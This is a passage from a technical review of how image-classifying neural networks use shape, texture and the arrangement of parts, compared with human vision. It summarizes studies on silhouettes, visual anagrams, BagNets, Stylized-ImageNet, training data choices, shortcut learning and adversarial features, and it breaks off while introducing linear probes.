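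The 2023 study also tested other spatial relations. One task was to determine whether a dot was inside or outside a closed figure surrounded by stray bits of contour. AlexNet stayed at chance when only its last layer was retrained, which suggests that its ImageNet features held little usable information about enclosure. That would fit its failure on outlines, since recognizing an object from its outline requires treating the enclosed region as the object. Retraining all the weights brought accuracy to 74%, and to about 66% on new kinds of figure, but follow-up tests indicated that the network was using some other cue that correlated with being inside. People learned the rule from a few examples and easily applied it to the new figures.

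### Animals with the lower half reversed

Six hand-scrambled silhouettes are a small sample, and a pile of displaced parts doesn't look like any object. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, therefore made a gentler change to a whole dataset of animal silhouettes. To create what they called "Frankensteins", they cut each animal in half horizontally, mirrored the lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. If a bear faces left, its front legs end up under its rump and its hind legs under its head. The change preserves all the legs and ears and nearly every stretch of contour away from the join.

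YFile, York University's news site, reported that people found the Frankensteins harder to recognise than the intact animals, while the networks did about equally well on both. The researchers also tested networks whose training or architecture had been changed to make them more like the brain. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), none of these changes made the networks sensitive to how the parts were arranged, and no network could accurately predict people's answers on individual pictures. Elder suspects that naming categories is too narrow a task, and that networks would need to solve a wider range of problems about objects to become sensitive to configuration as people are.

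The later work on visual anagrams points out two limits of this method. Mirroring does not change a symmetrical shape, such as a turtle seen from above, and a displaced part can be hard to notice in a black silhouette because it has no inner detail. Scoring is a further problem, because the right answer for a reversed bear is still "bear". A network that detects that the legs are wrong but has no better label among its categories will score just as well as one that ignores the arrangement. Equal accuracy on both versions therefore shows that the network did not need the arrangement to classify the object, but it does not show that the network did not encode it.

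Evidence from faces suggests that convolution itself doesn't prevent a network from learning how parts are arranged. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that Inception and ResNet, two networks with quite different designs, detected changes in the layout of a face as well as changes to the eyes, nose or mouth. Both had been trained to recognise faces. All faces have the same parts in the same order, so a network has to use finer differences to tell people apart, including the spacing of the parts. Training on ImageNet rarely requires this, since few of its categories differ only in how their parts are arranged. The face result doesn't imply that the same networks would handle the larger rearrangements in a Frankenstein, because moving two eyes slightly further apart also changes the local image between them.

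### One set of patches, two animals

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi and colleagues at Harvard, uses visual anagrams, which are sets of 16 square patches that show, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Each arrangement has its own correct answer, so the anagrams avoid the scoring problem of the Frankensteins.

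A diffusion model makes the patches by estimating which part of a picture is noise, given a description of what the picture should show. The program starts with pure noise, divides it into a 4-by-4 grid and picks a random reordering $\pi$ of the squares. At each step, the model makes two estimates. It estimates the noise in the picture as it stands, on the assumption that a wolf is underneath. The program then reorders the squares, and the model estimates the noise in the reordered picture, on the assumption that an elephant is underneath. The program puts the squares of the second estimate back in their original places and combines the two:

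$$\hat\epsilon \;\propto\; \epsilon(z,\ \text{wolf}) + \pi^{-1}\big[\epsilon(\pi(z),\ \text{elephant})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the current picture, $\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of its noise, and $\pi^{-1}$ reverses the reordering. Removing a little of the combined noise moves the picture towards a wolf in one order and towards an elephant in the other. After many such steps, each patch is a compromise that can form part of either animal. A second round of diffusion enlarges the result to 256 by 256 pixels, making each patch 64 pixels wide. Every description specified a painting in black on a grey background, so that colour and surface would not reveal the animal.

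Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal: bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which it does:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and}\ \hat y(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

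where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures of pair $i$, $y$ is the correct animal, $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses among nine animals gets both right with a probability of 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 in 81. That is 1.2%, less than one pair in 72.

The Configural Shape Score counts a pair only when the network labels both pictures correctly, and an example with four pairs shows why. The two pictures in each pair contain the same patches in different arrangements, so a network that ignores arrangement gives both the same label, such as "wolf" for both the wolf and the elephant. If that label is always right for one of the two, the network labels four of the eight pictures correctly, but its score is 0%. A second network that labels both pictures correctly in two pairs and neither in the other two also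 gets four of the eight right, but its score is 50%.

The table gives results for five of the 86 trained models and for a ViT-B/16 with rotary positions, which the team tested in a separate comparison of ways to encode position. BagNet-9 is a variant of ResNet-50 whose units each respond to a region at most 9 pixels wide. SigLIP is a language-aligned model similar to CLIP.

| Model | Training signal | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
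|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | category labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary positions | category labels | 37 | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images alone | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images and captions | 56 | 77.8% |

People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of noise, and then clicked on one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a reference line but don't state its value. The best models come close to the human score.

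SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 make the most instructive comparison because they are transformers of the same size with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 75.0% and 76.4%. Yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams, a difference that accuracy on photographs did not predict. The smaller gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is only five pairs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall ranking is reliable, because the team repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and the models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99.

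*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) sums up these results by saying that supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers fail the test. That is a little too broad, because the transformers with rotary position encoding (fourth row of the table) scored about twice as high as the ordinary one, and they too were trained only on category labels. Rotary encoding builds the distance and direction between two patches into the comparison that attention makes, while the ordinary model learns a vector for each position. If their training was otherwise the same, a good part of the ordinary transformer's weakness comes from how it represents position.

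### What a low or high score could hide

Anagrams are black paintings made by a machine, and ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. SigLIP trained on captioned images from the web, which include far more paintings, so its advantage may just reflect greater exposure to the style. The score would magnify such an advantage because a model must name both pictures correctly to get credit. If a model's errors on the two pictures were independent, a score of 16.7% would correspond to naming 41% of single pictures correctly, and 77.8% to naming 88%.

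Doshi and colleagues reply that style can't explain the low scores, because even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures. This helps, but it doesn't settle how much of the gap comes from style, since a model could classify some of the paintings correctly and still be less accurate on them than SigLIP. It would be more informative to count how often a model gives both pictures in a pair the same label. Labeling both the wolf and the elephant "wolf" suggests that the model isn't using the arrangement of the parts, whereas labeling the elephant "frog" could have many causes.

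A high score might also be misleading. When patches move, new contours form where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the elephant from a few of these joins without taking in the rest. The three BagNets provide a check on this because their receptive fields, at most 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, can straddle a join but can't take in two whole patches. They name 41%, 55% and 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but solved only 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 anagrams. Random guessing would get four or more right only about 1% of the time, so the largest BagNet may have gained a little from the joins, but far too little to explain SigLIP's score of 56.

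This is stronger evidence against reliance on very small regions than it is for use of the whole animal. A model that recognised a head from three or four neighbouring patches could do well on many anagrams without using the position of the legs. Experiments that block attention between patches in DINOv2 give a better idea of the distances involved, and suggest that patches further apart than immediate neighbours matter.

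The pictures also differ slightly in content, even though they share the same patches. The program crops each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before giving it to a model, which removes a 16-pixel strip along each side. A patch in the corner of the wolf and the middle of the elephant therefore appears whole only in the elephant. The BagNets' low scores suggest that this difference is of little use, at least to models confined to small regions.

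### Arrangement and shape bias

One might expect models with a high shape bias to do well on anagrams, and to some extent they do. Across the 86 models, the correlation was 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used an adjusted shape bias that penalises models for naming neither cue:

$$\text{adjusted shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{N_s}{N_s+N_t}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N_s}{N}}$$

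where $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of shape and texture answers and $N$ is the number of pictures. The adjustment separates the two imaginary models that Kim and colleagues used as a warning. The one that names the shape on 80% of pictures and the texture on 20% keeps a score of 0.80, while the one that names them on 8% and 2% drops from 0.80 to 0.25.

Even with this correction, methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram scores. These methods included training on photographs repainted in artistic styles, adversarial training (which uses images altered to mislead the network), and silencing all but the most active units in each layer.

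An earlier study by the same group, *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), found the same pattern with photographs. It compared a network's internal activity for a photograph with its activity for altered versions. The study's index is the average similarity after shifting, turning or resizing the photograph, minus the similarity after cutting it into squares and shuffling them. A perfect score of 1 means that the activity stays the same when the object moves and changes completely when its parts are rearranged. Training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81 but its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. The index measures sensitivity to arrangement less precisely than the anagrams do, because a network also scores lower for responding differently to a church turned on its side, which has nothing to do with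 how the parts are arranged. The two measures have different weaknesses, but both indicate that a network can come to favour shape over texture without getting much better at registering arrangement.

The Configural Shape Score also correlates more strongly than shape bias does with accuracy on noisy images (0.81 against 0.62) and with relying on the object more than the background (0.76 against 0.32). Models with better training tend to do well on many tests at once, so these correlations don't show that sensitivity to how parts are arranged makes a model robust.

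### Why good anagram solvers can still trail people on silhouettes

SigLIP comes close to people on anagrams, but in Kato and He's study even language-aligned models fell short of people on bare silhouettes. These results are compatible because the tests require different abilities. The patches of an anagram can show internal details, such as an eye, the line of a jaw or the shading on a flank, and the model has to combine these parts according to their positions. A silhouette has no internal details, so the observer must find the parts in the outline, for instance by deciding which bulge is a head and where the neck begins. A model that is good at relating parts it can detect may still be poor at finding them in a plain black shape.

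The number of options also matters. The anagram test offers nine animals, so a rough idea of the layout may be enough to exclude the other eight, whereas Kato and He used 48 categories. Unfamiliarity may also reduce performance more on silhouettes, since VGG-19 did worse when the black figures were changed to white or red.

There is more direct evidence that networks and people use outlines differently. One can describe an outline as a sum of waves running around it:

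$$z(s) = \sum_k a_k\, e^{i(2\pi k s + \phi_k)}$$

where $z(s)$ is the point reached after going a fraction $s$ of the way round. Waves with small $k$ give the broad form of an animal, and waves with large $k$ add the ears and toes. The amplitude $a_k$ determines how strong a wave is, and the phase $\phi_k$ determines where along the outline its bumps fall. Keeping the amplitudes and randomising the phases is a little like keeping a texture, because the outline remains just as bumpy but the bumps are in the wrong places.

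In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) had 68 people and three networks (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) sort animal silhouettes into nine categories. In one version they deleted all waves above a cutoff frequency, which left a smooth blob. In another they kept those waves but randomised their phases. Compared with their performance on the blob, people did slightly worse with the randomised waves and the networks did much better.

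The networks improved partly because bumps made the silhouettes look more natural. To separate this effect from real information about the animal, the team replaced the amplitudes with typical values that were the same for every species. ViT and Swin then did worse than with the true amplitudes, so they had been using how bumpy each animal's outline was, even with the bumps in the wrong places. People used the broad form more effectively than the networks did, but relied on the phases being correct. The study did not include SigLIP or DINOv2, so it can't show whether the models that do best on anagrams treat outlines the same way.

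## Networks built or trained to isolate the cause

Existing networks usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one handles shape better than another. SigLIP solved over three times as many anagrams as an ordinary ViT-B/16 of the same size, but it was trained on different images, and with captions instead of category labels, and either difference could explain the result. To narrow down the cause, researchers change one thing about a network's design or training, keep the rest the same, and compare the result with the original. Limiting what a network can compute shows what the task requires. Altering the training photographs so that a cue no longer predicts the label shows whether the data made the network favour that cue. However, each change produces a new network, whose behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original.

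### Networks limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cover a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in a photograph 224 pixels wide. BagNets are named after bag-of-features models, older programs that counted small visual elements in an image and ignored their positions.

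A BagNet computes 2,048 activities for each patch, converts them into evidence for each of the 1,000 categories, and averages the evidence over all the patches. ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a weighted sum, but by then each position can contain information from most of the photograph. In a BagNet, distant parts of the picture can't influence each other's contributions at all. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ are changes to parts of a picture $x$ that lie further apart than the width of a patch, the score $s$ for any category obeys

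$$s(x) - s\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[s(x) - s(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

Covering a bicycle's front wheel and saddle together therefore lowers the bicycle score by exactly the sum of the drops from covering each alone. By the same logic, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

Even so, the version with 9-pixel patches, each covering about one six-hundredth of the picture, has the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Random guessing would achieve 0.5%. Accuracy rises to 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, roughly the level of AlexNet, and to 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

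Because each patch contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches provided the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, since anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The strongest evidence for flamingos came from their beaks, and for book jackets from printed letters, so the network misclassified a miniskirt photographed with lettering as a book jacket. It also misclassified a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the cucumber beside it. Much of the evidence came from the edges of objects, or from the eyes and legs of animals. The patches therefore contain local shape as well as texture, and the success of BagNets doesn't show that texture alone is enough to recognize objects.

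It does show that the task hardly requires global shape, which is the weaker form of the texture hypothesis. Brendel and Bethge looked separately for signs that ordinary networks ignore it. VGG-16's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, though two networks trained on the same labels would agree substantially whatever cues they used. Stronger evidence is that VGG-16 nearly satisfied the equation above for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so their scores depended more on combinations of distant parts.

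In another test, VGG-16 reached 79.4% accuracy on photographs scrambled into textures, down from 90.1% on the originals. However, the scrambling algorithm preserves the statistics of activity in a network's hidden layers, and it works for VGG but not for ResNets. The evidence for the stronger form of the texture hypothesis is therefore good for VGG-16 but much weaker for its successors.

### Photographs repainted in the style of paintings

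If small patches are enough for most of ImageNet, training on it puts little pressure on a network to learn anything more. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by creating Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture is repainted in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Their method, AdaIN, keeps the layout of the photograph's feature maps but gives each map the mean and spread of the painting's. A lemur keeps its pose and outline but takes on the colours and brushwork of an unrelated painting. Since the style is unrelated to the category, colours and textures no longer predict the label. The cue-conflict images were made with a different, slower algorithm, as a precaution against networks that merely adapt to one repainting method.

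The table gives top-five accuracies. The figures for the two larger BagNets differ slightly from Brendel and Bethge's own.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted photographs | Trained on repainted photographs, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
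| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Repainting the images lowered accuracy by 60 points for the smallest BagNet but only 14 for ResNet-50. It therefore destroys most of the evidence in very small patches but leaves evidence that a network with larger receptive fields can use. On the cue-conflict images, the retrained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Because the architecture had not changed, this is strong evidence that ImageNet's photographs, not convolution itself, caused much of the texture bias.

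The 82.6% in the last column may overstate how much ResNet-50 learned from paintings about labeling photographs. Geirhos and colleagues began this training with weights already trained on ImageNet, because that gave better results, so some of that score may be left over from the earlier training.

They also reported practical benefits, which are harder to credit to shape. One was in object detection, which requires a program to draw a box around each object. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, and then again on ImageNet, scored 75.1 out of 100 on a standard detection test, against 70.7 for the ordinary network. But the network trained on repainted photographs alone, whose shape bias was 81%, scored 70.6. Only the mixture improved detection, and it also contained twice as many pictures. The mixture also reduced a standard measure of error on distorted photographs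 from 76.7 to 69.3. In a separate set of tests, the network trained only on repainted photographs handled nearly every distortion better than the ordinary one did, but not blur. Paintings are full of sharp edges, and a network that depends on them would do worse when blur removes them.

### A higher shape bias without better use of arrangement

Training on repainted photographs hardly improved the Configural Shape Score, despite its effect on shape bias. Adversarial training and silencing the less active units hardly improved the score either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that larger alterations to the images used in adversarial training increased shape bias but did not change the Configural Shape Score.

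The BagNet results suggest why repainting had so little effect. A BagNet confined to patches 33 pixels wide still gets 48.9% on the repainted photographs, so patches of that size retain a fair amount of evidence. An ear or the rim of a wheel fits into one. A network can therefore reduce its errors on Stylized-ImageNet by switching from fur to ears, without learning where on the animal the ears belong. The dataset rewards a network for integrating information over long distances, though the anagram scores suggest that the reward was weak. It does not force the network to do so, contrary to how Geirhos and colleagues describe it.

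### Crops, colours and training objectives

Photographs restyled as random paintings are unusual training data, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for more ordinary causes of texture bias. They first checked that convolutional networks have no particular difficulty with shape, by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct label. Navon figures, large letters made of copies of a small letter, gave the fairest comparison because the shapes and textures are the same 26 letters and differ only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster.

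The next suspected cause was the way people prepare the training photographs. They usually show the network a random crop of each photograph, which may be as little as 8% of its area, stretched to full size. A crop that small from a picture of a Samoyed might contain only fur. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50. They then distorted the photographs' colours and added blur and noise. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

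| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
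| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

A network's shape bias can rise just because it gets worse at recognizing texture, but here ResNet-50 also got better at recognizing shape. From the first row to the last, the share of images on which its answer matched the shape more than tripled, while the share on which it matched either the shape or the texture stayed at about 60%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's categories also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, as one would expect if texture is useful there, for instance in telling apart dogs of similar build.

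The training objective mattered less than how the training photographs were distorted. SimCLR is a self-supervised method in which a network learns to give similar activity to differently distorted versions of the same photograph. Shape bias was 21.9% with ordinary training on labels, 37.0% with SimCLR, and 40.4% when a network learned from labels with SimCLR's distortions. Replacing convolution with a form of local attention made little difference; shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution.

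These results concern shape bias and can't safely be extended to the arrangement of parts. The models that do best on anagrams are self-supervised or language-aligned transformers, and nobody has yet shown that better crops and some blur would bring a ResNet-50 close to their performance.

### Training modelled on infants and event cameras

Newborns also see blurred images with weak colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gathered decades of measurements of how human sight matures from birth to age 25, and altered the training photographs to match. The pictures start blurred and nearly colourless, and a filter removes any pattern with too little contrast. They then sharpen gradually. In the main version, each pass through the training set represents about two months of life. All tests use normal, sharp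 images.

The team trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The variant tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%, so a higher shape bias doesn't always lower accuracy. A balanced variant reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the variant tuned for shape reached 90%, within the range of human scores.

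To find which part of the treatment increased shape bias, Lu and colleagues trained networks with each part alone. Blur, which earlier work had usually suspected as the cause, raised shape bias only to 41%, while the contrast filter raised it to 73%. They suggest that strong contrasts in a photograph mostly mark the large structure of objects, while faint ones mostly belong to textures. The order of the treatment also mattered, because shuffling it in time produced fewer shape answers.

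They also tested the use of global shape more directly, with pictures of natural scenes whose elements together form a hidden abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.7% of the time, one trained on repainted photographs 14.3%, and the variant tuned for shape 36.2%. This is better evidence than any shape bias score that the use of overall form changed, although that variant still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes. Blurring a picture probably makes its hidden shape easier to see, so the early training may have served as practice for the test.

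In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used an event camera to remove texture from a network's training images. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it responds more reliably to edges than to surfaces. They trained a network on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor, then used it as the teacher for an ordinary ResNet-34. The student was trained on normal photographs to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, a technique called distillation. Its shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, while its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues describe such students as approaching the human range, but 37.5% is still far below the human score of about 96%.

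In their control experiment, a teacher trained on edge maps, which are outline drawings computed from the photographs, improved the student's accuracy on sketches almost as much as the event-camera teacher did (4.2 points against 4.4), but raised shape bias only to 27.0%. A training method can evidently improve a network's recognition of line drawings without doing much for its preference for shape when shape and texture conflict. Kihara and colleagues also warn against treating a preference for shape as reliance on it.

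In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) trained a small network first on line drawings and then on the colour photographs the drawings were made from. It scored 73.6% on photographs and 29.5% on drawings, compared with 68.8% and 16.7% for a network trained only on the photographs. Some of the gain on photographs may come from the extra round of training, but starting with versions in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so the drawings themselves seem to have helped. On ImageNet, the gain on photographs was only about one percentage point.

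### Why training favours some cues over others

All these remedies make texture less useful during training, but they don't show why networks rely on texture in the first place, when shape is useful too. A shortcut is a cue that a network relies on because it works in training, although it doesn't define the category and may fail elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that could make a cue a shortcut. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the image, which depends on things like how many pixels it covers.

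To vary the two independently, they made artificial data with two categories, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two cues. The value of cue $i$ varies around $\mu_i$ in one category and around $-\mu_i$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the category from the sign of the cue is then right with probability

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

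which is the cue's predictivity. Before the data reach the network, each cue is multiplied by a factor $a_i$, its availability. The multiplication adds no information, so an ideal classifier would ignore it.

When two cues were equally predictive, trained networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred that cue even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger preference. The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours indicated the category. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even though the square's colour predicted the category better.

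The paper also contains a proof for very wide networks with two layers, under some simplifying approximations. If the units are linear, availability makes no difference. If they replace negative sums with zero, as the units of ResNet-50 do, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 whenever

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

Suppose that fur indicates the right category 80% of the time and body shape 90% of the time. Then $\mu$ is 0.84 for fur and 1.28 for shape. If both are equally available, the network is more sensitive to shape. If fur is twice as available, its score rises to 1.68 against 1.28 for shape, and the network is more sensitive to fur. These numbers are only illustrative, and the theorem gives the direction of the preference but not its strength in a real network.

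Texture should be highly available, since an animal's coat covers far more pixels than its outline and, as Khurshudov noted of the leopard, persists in every pose. Wolff and Wolff's experiments fit this account, because the cue that covered more pixels tended to determine the classification. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found further support when they trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

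Predictivity and availability are less separate in practice than their definitions suggest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as it became more closely correlated with the correct label. In natural photographs, where researchers can't set either one directly, it may be impossible to say how much each contributes to networks' preference for texture. The account does establish that this preference doesn't mean networks are unable to learn shape. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* shows this with very simple pictures, such as upright and flat rectangles. Networks classified them by colour or texture when they could, but could learn to classify plain grey ones by shape.

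### Predictive cues that people ignore

On this account, people and networks might differ only in what they learned from. A child sees objects in changing light and from many sides, conditions in which shape is a reliable guide, while a network is trained on ImageNet. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this by teaching people and networks the same new objects. The objects were figures built from coloured patches, in five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each category had its own overall shape and a second cue. Depending on the version of the experiment, this cue was a patch of a certain colour in a fixed place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

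At first, both cues predicted the category perfectly, and then the team tested each cue alone. For each of the first three non-shape cues, the 25 people in each group had learned the shape but scored between 20% and 24% on the other cue, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had learned some of both and favoured the non-shape cue.

The researchers then made shape less useful by including it in only 80% of the training pictures, while the other cue was in all of them. The network switched almost completely to the better cue. People kept using shape and still scored at chance on the better cue, except when that cue was the colour of the whole figure. About half of them relied on colour when both cues were equally good, and 18 of 25 did when colour was better.

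A shape bias produced by training can be lost when new data make another cue more predictive. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which started with a strong shape bias. It too came to prefer a patch or segment once that cue was more predictive than shape, even with all but the last of its 50 layers frozen. Its features had evidently kept enough information about patches and segments to be useful.

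People's preference seems to have a different source. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the consistent shapes, people learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly and reached 52% with patch size, but stayed at chance with the single patch and the single segment. The network learned all four cues. Another group of people did no better, even though they were told exactly what to look for, saw each picture for three seconds instead of one, and could earn a larger bonus. Tracking five segments and remembering which colour goes with which category may be too much for human working memory, a limit that doesn't apply to a network.

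People might keep relying on shape because they have spent a lifetime recognising things by it, and the experiment can't fully exclude this. Its local cues also aren't much like fur, which people notice easily. But the experiment casts doubt on the simple idea that a network given the right pictures would come to prefer shape for the same reason that people do.

### Predictive cues that people cannot see

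Malhotra's participants could see the patch they failed to use. Photographs also contain predictive patterns that people can't see, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial examples are images with tiny alterations that people don't notice, calculated to change a network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these alterations often change something that helps to predict the category, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as a quirk of the networks.

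Their definitions treat a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, for example a measure of how furry it is. With two categories, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst possible small change $\delta$ to every image:

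$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not.

The central experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training photograph, the researchers computed a tiny change that made a trained network misclassify it, for example classifying a picture of a dog as "cat" even though people still saw a dog. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network from scratch on only these apparently mislabelled pictures. They then tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

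In one version, they chose the new label at random for each picture. In the other, they followed a fixed rule that labeled every dog a cat, every cat something else, and so on. The fixed rule is a harder test because a network could learn the training set from visible cues alone, and would then label every real dog a cat. The table shows accuracy on normal photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and from a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

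| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and following the visible cues under the fixed rule would give less. The new networks can only have learned to recognise real cats from what the alterations added to pictures of dogs. Patterns peculiar to the network used to compute the alterations would not have helped with unaltered photographs, so the alterations also contained patterns that occur in normal photographs of cats and help to identify them.

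This means that a label that looks absurd can still rest on evidence that usually works. It also means that photographs contain cues beyond shape, texture and colour as people understand them. The experiment doesn't show that the invisible patterns are texture, though the two may overlap, since training against adversarial alterations also raises shape bias.

Other researchers accepted the experiment but disputed what could be concluded from it. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the new label, and found that a network could get some accuracy from this evidence when the labels were random. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the effect but describe it as small. The effect can't explain the results under the fixed rule, where the visible evidence strongly favors the wrong category. Goh also showed that the definitions are too loose, because adding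 useless noise to a robust feature can produce one that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such features would have failed on normal photographs, and theirs did not.

Preetum Nakkiran disputes the claim in the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues. He constructed adversarial alterations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on these learned nothing that helped with normal photographs, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their result leaves room for other causes. One candidate is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for alterations that fool a network without adding or removing any predictive feature.

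## Shape information that is present in a network but not used

When ResNet-50 labels an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", the network may contain no information about the cat's outline, or that information may reach the last layer but affect the label less than the skin does. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out which happened.

### Reading shape with a linear probe

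The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that researchers train on the activity of one layer. To check whether a layer registers shape, they first freeze the network, so that its weights can't change, and record the layer's activities $h$ for each of a set of images. They label every image with its shape category, whatever the network itself answered. They then train a single layer of new weights $W$ and constants $b$ to predict those labels:

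$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

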